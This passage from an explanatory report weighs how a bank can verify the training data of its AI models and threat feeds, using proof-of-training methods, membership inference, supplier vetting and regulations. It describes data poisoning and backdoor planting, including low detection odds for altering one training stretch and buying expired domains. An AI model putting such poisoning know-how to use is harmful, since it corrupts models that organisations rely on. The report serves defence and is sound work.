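In 1,620 training runs with models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the system rejected every run in which the scientist had corrupted the labels or tampered with the updates. It caught the corrupted labels because the verifier re-ran parts of the training on the agreed data, where the labels were intact. If the agreed data had contained false labels, the scientist and the verifier would both have trained on them, and the check would have passed.

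Made-up results were harder to catch. Runs in which a scientist had invented 10 per cent of the results passed 31 to 47 per cent of the time, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts a pass rate of about 35 per cent with ten checks, and catching 95 per cent of these runs would take 29 checks. No run passed when half of it was invented. The statistical comparison was almost useless here, because the scientists had copied genuine statistics from earlier in the run. A scientist who altered only one stretch, perhaps to plant a backdoor, would have a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of being caught.

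Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trains a second model. Re-running the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for most of the detection, but the verifier needed the second model to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate.

### What the developer has to provide

| Method | What the developer provides | Cost | Largest model tested |
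|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All data, code and starting parameters | The same as the original training | Not applicable |
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, and data for the chosen stretches | About 6% of retraining for 59 checks in 1,000 stretches | No size given here |
| Proof-of-training-data | All data, code and checkpoints | From 1.3% of the original training | 1 billion parameters |
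| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA) | Commitments and a proof of every step | About 140 times ordinary training for the developer, seconds for the buyer | 13 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Training Witnesses | A record made during training, and the parameters | Up to 19% more training time | 2 billion |
| SciCheck | Checkpoints, and a plan and data agreed in advance | 1.5 to 2.3 times retraining for the verifier | 500,000 |

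Every method in the table needs the developer's help, and most need it before training starts. If the developer of the bank's model didn't save checkpoints or commit to its training data, it can't create trustworthy checkpoints or commitments now. The bank could ask for them in its next contract, but one customer may not have enough influence to change how a large developer trains its models.

### Testing the finished model

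The bank can still test the model without the developer's help. In membership inference, a tester checks whether the model predicts a particular text better than similar text that wasn't in its training data. A model that completes an obscure document word for word was probably trained on it or on a copy.

Most cases are less clear. The memorisation that Choi and colleagues measured peaks soon after the model is trained on a record and then fades, so a test on the finished model detects only what remains. Their auditor can compare checkpoints from before and after training on the record, while the bank has only the last one. A model could also predict an ordinary payroll email well without having been trained on it, because thousands of other emails resemble it. A poor prediction doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data, since the memorisation may have faded. Akgül and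 colleagues cite research showing that membership inference can't reliably confirm or rule out the use of a particular record.

Marking data in advance gives stronger evidence. *OVIG* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including watermarks and "radioactive" data, which leave a detectable trace in any model trained on them. The planted text in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose. The bank could mark its own documents before publishing them and later test whether a model had learned from them. But this works only for data the bank has marked, so the bank can't use it to check whether the developer's list of other sources is true or complete.

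## Relying on trusted sources and suppliers

The bank can't examine the data behind its licensed language model, and it doesn't have time to investigate 5,000 threat-feed entries a day. In both cases it can check the supplier instead. When security teams talk about using trusted sources, they usually mean judging how a company collects, checks and protects its data, then accepting what it delivers without opening most of the records.

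Investigating a single day's entries at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, while two employees spending a full week assessing the supplier would use only 80. But an assessment gives the bank evidence about the supplier's habits rather than the records, and a careful company can still deliver bad data.

### Choosing a supplier and keeping control of its data

The bank would start with a list of approved sources. It would ask each candidate supplier how it decides that an address is malicious, which other feeds it draws on, who can edit its database and how quickly it reports errors. Each approval should cover one product for one use, because a supplier may research its ransomware feed carefully but buy its phishing feed from another company.

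The contract should require every delivery to include a digital signature and metadata, a short description of who collected the entries, when, by what method and under what licence. The bank's import software can then refuse any file with an empty field or an invalid signature. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend that the buyer also sign the dataset on arrival. If a fault appears later, the two signatures help show whether it was already in the file the supplier sent.

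Before using the feed, analysts can investigate a random sample. If they check 300 entries from one delivery and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its entries are false, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That takes 50 hours and costs $4,000 at $80 an hour. The result applies only to that delivery, so the bank might then investigate ten random entries a day, for about $49,000 a year. If 1 per cent of the entries had been false during the week of the March intrusion, these daily checks would have had about an even chance of including a false one that week. If 10 per cent had been false, the checks would almost certainly have included one within the week, and probably on the first day.

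A contract can also make the supplier pay for damage that bad data causes, though suppliers usually try to cap the amount. If the cap equals a yearly fee of $100,000 and a failure costs the bank $2 million, the contract covers a twentieth of the loss. Compensation also doesn't fix the model, which keeps whatever it has learned. The clause is probably more useful as an incentive to supply good data, and a supplier's refusal to accept any liability gives the bank some indication of how much the supplier trusts its own data.

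Finally, the bank needs to be able to remove data after adding it. This requires prompt notice of intrusions, a lineage record to locate the affected entries, and an older model to use while the team retrains. The bank should watch for a clause that makes it delete its copies when the contract ends. Such a clause would stop it from investigating a fault discovered a year later, when models trained on the data might still be running.

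### Advice from the security agencies

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend using authoritative sources "to the extent possible" and give separate advice for each kind of outside data.

| What the team uses | What the agencies recommend | Limits they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Curated lists of web content, such as LAION-2B | Curators publish a hash of each item, collect the items again periodically and certify the list; users discard anything that fails the hash check | Curators can certify only to the best of their ability |
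| Regular copies of a site, such as Wikipedia | Users take only copies that a trusted party has verified; the site randomises the order of copying or freezes edits for review | Reviewers can miss subtle edits that look valid |
| Web crawls | Users accept content only if many websites agree on it | No curator looks for bad edits, and no original exists to compare with |
| Another developer's model | Users get assurances about the data and its sources, and review the developer's security claims | No settled method exists for filtering data at this scale |

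The agencies also suggest that buyers ask dataset and model suppliers to certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens this a great deal, because a supplier that has never looked for poisoning can honestly sign. The certificate would mean more if the supplier also described its search and reported how many planted test records it found. The agencies partly address this, since they would ideally like developers to provide test results as evidence that their filters work.

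Their description of a good model supplier has a similar weakness. They consider the most reliable suppliers to be those who assure customers that they "do everything possible" to keep out poisoned data, but a careless supplier can give the same assurance.

For web crawls, the agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". This is consistent with their advice to use authoritative sources, because a domain is not a supplier in the sense used here. The website's operator has no contract with the model's developer, and the domain can change owners without notice, as Carlini and colleagues showed by buying expired domains.

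The agencies prefer data that multiple websites agree on. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This is sensible for stable, widely published facts but works less well where websites copy one another, because one false story can appear on fifty sites within a day. It also discards anything that appears on only one site, which for a security team could include the first report of a new attack.

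The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until there is a better way to establish trust. A small firm can follow this advice for the data it collects itself, but if it uses a large language model, it almost certainly depends on web-crawled data.

### The British code and the European standard

From May to August 2024, the UK government consulted on a draft code of practice for AI security. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Roughly 17 of the individual respondents (44 per cent) were cybersecurity or IT professionals. The results therefore mostly reflect the positions of companies and trade bodies.

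Of the 106 respondents who answered the question on securing the supply chain, 83 per cent supported the principle and 8 per cent opposed it. Of the 102 who answered the question on documenting data and models, 87 per cent supported the principle and 6 per cent opposed it. Support for the supply-chain principle was the lowest of the twelve principles, though the highest was only 90 per cent.

The government reports that fewer than 15 per cent of respondents to each question called these two principles too burdensome. If that means 15 per cent of those who wrote comments, at most nine people out of 62 made this complaint about the supply-chain principle and at most six out of 46 about the documentation principle. More respondents asked for more guidance on the supply-chain principle than complained about the burden, so some organisations may have been more unsure what the work involved than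 worried about doing it.

Organisations can easily support a principle before working out what it will cost. When the government asked whether the code would have financial or other effects on them, 62 per cent of the 65 organisations that answered expected some, but very few gave any figures.

The final version of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow the code and "should" for recommendations. After the consultation, the government changed the provision on publishing hashes from "should" to "shall". It kept sharing documentation with customers as a recommendation because it accepted that some developers would find this complicated.

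The code gives the bank only limited help in checking training data. The hashes cover the parts of a model that a developer supplies to others, so the bank could confirm that its downloaded copy matches the one the developer released, but they don't cover datasets. Developers must record how they obtained public training data and where it came from, and the record should include at least the source and the time of collection. The code requires this because people are likely to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". But a developer could meet every requirement without ever showing the record to a customer.

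The code also requires buyers to carry out due diligence on outside suppliers and to test released models again before using them. A buyer that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other controls. The code's example of a justification is that no other supplier was available, so a buyer with no real choice can still comply. The duty to check data also depends on an organisation's access to it, so two firms could both comply even if one inspected its data closely and the other saw none.

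The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a version of the code as a technical specification in April 2025. In December it became a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its provisions on suppliers and documentation repeat the British code almost word for word and still only recommend sharing the documentation.

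ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a magazine article, presents the new status as a way to lower compliance costs and support the EU's AI Act. However, a company that meets the standard isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, create that presumption. By October 2026 there was only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

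### What the law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to verify training data. The data used for a high-risk system must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people or situations the system will deal with, and be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must also have suitable procedures covering the data's origin, labelling and cleaning.

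The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out the legal text's qualification and says that datasets must be "free of errors". The Commission notes that its summaries are not binding, but a security manager who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that no large dataset complies. A lawyer who read the article itself would ask what the developer could have done with the methods available.

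Few security tools fall under this article. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, recruitment and safety components of critical infrastructure. The bank's credit-scoring model would count as high-risk, but its phishing filter probably wouldn't, because under one of the Act's recitals a component used only for cybersecurity is not a safety component.

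The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duty concerning training data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | Data as free of errors as possible, with procedures for its origin and preparation | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
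| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Public summary of training content | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use | Public description of the datasets | 1 January 2026 |

The developer of the bank's language model must publish a summary of the model's training content, in the form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission responsible for these models, explained in a presentation that a summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets.

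The European Commission's *General FAQ* names copyright holders as an example of the people the summary should help. A list of sources may be enough to tell a publisher whether its archive is in the training data, but the bank's security team wants to know whether anyone tampered with the archive. For crawled text, the template asks large developers to list only the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken, so an attacker's page could easily be on a domain that isn't listed.

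California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires a somewhat similar description. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity. A company that buys a generative AI tool made only for security may therefore get less information than one that buys a general chatbot.

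In both public descriptions, developers report on themselves. Neither rule requires an outsider to examine a set number of training records, as the sampling method in China's standard does.

### A common format for provenance

A public summary is written for people, but the bank's import software needs the same facts in the same fields every time. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published a first version of its Data Provenance Standards for this purpose in 2024. The standards define three groups of metadata fields, covering a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use.

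An OASIS committee is turning this work into an open standard and released a draft for comment in May 2026. The committee still has to deal with the comments and approve a specification, which would need a further vote by OASIS members to become a full OASIS standard. A supplier that adopts the draft may have to rename or add fields later.

If the bank bought ten feeds, a common format would save it from writing ten different import checks. Its software could reject any delivery whose licence forbids training, or whose collection date is later than its delivery date, but it would still accept a false entry that is consistent with all the others. The NSA and its partners recommend such checks for completeness and consistency, and warn that an attacker might alter the metadata as well as the data.

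### Licensed, in-house and synthetic data

The bank could also replace doubtful sources by licensing data from a known publisher, using only its own records, or generating artificial examples.

Licensed data comes with permission to use it and somebody to hold responsible. For a company whose main worry is copyright, this may solve most of the problem. But a licence to train on a news archive doesn't show whether the articles are correct or whether an intruder has edited them since publication.

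With in-house data, the bank controls storage and labelling, and it can ask its own staff about a doubtful record. But protecting privacy makes the data harder to verify. The NSA and its partners recommend replacing sensitive details with "inauthentic but realistic information" where possible. If the bank does this to the payroll email, the email no longer matches its original hash. If the software also replaces the link, an analyst can't see where the original led. The team would need to check and label each email before masking it, and keep the original under tighter access controls.

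Synthetic data can fill gaps in a collection without using any customer's details. But if another company's model generates the examples, the bank is again relying on training data it can't inspect.

The agencies recommend a simpler kind of artificial data as a defence against poisoning. A team makes small variations of its existing examples so that the clean ones outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the latter. The agencies specify that the poisoned examples must be few. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. If 20 of the bank's emails were planted and it made 20 variations of every email, the training set would contain 420 planted examples, in the same proportion as before. Nobody seems to have tested whether such variations count as much as separately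 planted emails, but it would be safer for the bank to look for planted emails before making the variations.

### How a trusted source can fail

A source earns a good reputation by satisfying its users, who may not have checked its data. CICIDS2017 was already one of the best-known datasets for detecting network attacks, and many researchers had trained models on it, when Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than a fifth of its traffic. Popularity may even discourage checking, since each user can assume somebody else has done it.

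The more widely customers trust a supplier's threat feed, the more attackers can gain by compromising it. An intruder who gets into the feed can send every customer corrupted files with valid signatures, whereas one who gets into a small company's files can corrupt only that company's model.

The supplier has suppliers of its own. Suppose that the feed draws on 20 sources, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one source has a serious fault that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, even if the bank has assessed its direct supplier thoroughly. The British code requires a buyer to investigate an outside provider, but only recommends making sure that the provider also follows the code. If every company did both, the checks would extend up the whole chain.

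Certificates can lose meaning in the same way. If each of the 20 sources certifies that it knows of no compromised data, the supplier can truthfully certify the same about the feed, even if none of the 21 companies has checked the data.

Small firms have less chance than the bank of getting useful answers. A firm with 30 employees that pays a few hundred dollars a month for a feed will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It can't send auditors, and the supplier won't worry about losing it as a customer. Large organisations struggle too. Most of those in Kiteworks' 2025 survey couldn't see how their partners handle data in AI systems.

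An industry group could assess a supplier once for all its members, which would spread the cost and give them some extra bargaining power. A certification scheme would have a similar effect, and a few respondents to the UK government consultation asked for one. European legislators have tried to help small companies by asking less of them. The Future of Life Institute's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones. This makes compliance easier for small developers, but their customers may receive less information.

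A strict list of approved sources can also leave out data that the model needs. Suppose six feeds together list 95 of every 100 malicious addresses that threaten the bank, but only two of the feeds have good metadata. If those two list 60, dropping the other four loses 35. Some of the best early reports of new attacks come from individual researchers and small groups, who may not have the staff to sign files or fill in metadata.

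The official texts do not resolve the conflict between relying on trusted sources and covering a topic fully. The NSA and its partners recommend authoritative sources, but also training data that represents all the relevant information on a topic. Article 10 of the EU AI Act likewise requires data to be both representative and as free of errors as possible. A team that narrows its sources to reduce errors may leave some kinds of attack out of its training data.

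### Matching the checks to the possible harm

Supporters of trusted sourcing can reply that a team doesn't have to treat all sources and uses alike. The bank could keep all six feeds, let only the two best-documented ones block addresses automatically, and use the other four as leads for analysts. A false entry in one of those four would then waste a few minutes of an analyst's time.

The British code requires organisations to consider cost and how much risk they are willing to accept when they choose their controls. The AI Act applies its strictest data rules only to high-risk systems. The NSA and its partners advise basing how often data is checked for changes over time on the application, with continuous monitoring in fields such as healthcare.

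The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. A check is worth its yearly cost C if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where p₀ is the yearly chance of a failure without the check, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss that a failure would cause. The ten daily investigations cost about $49,000 a year. If a bad feed could cost the bank $2 million, they are worth paying for as long as they reduce the chance of that loss by at least 2.5 percentage points. If the most it could lose is $100,000, they would have to reduce the chance by 49 points, which is hardly plausible.

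This is a good answer to the objection that thorough checks cost too much, but the bank would have to guess two of the three quantities on the right. Past failures are a poor guide to p₀ when the failure is an attack, because an attacker can choose the source the bank checks least. The loss can also grow without anybody reviewing it. A feed the bank approved for suggesting leads might be used two years later to train a model that blocks payments.

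The AI Act's risk categories don't settle the matter either, because they reflect possible harm to people's health, safety and rights. A phishing filter can be outside the high-risk category and still be one of the bank's most expensive systems to get wrong.

The bank has no training records to sample for the licensed language model, so it can't solve the problem by spending more and has to reduce L instead. The UK government code requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs. For example, the bank could let the model draft replies and summarise reports, but require an employee's approval before the model changes a supplier's account details or releases a payment.
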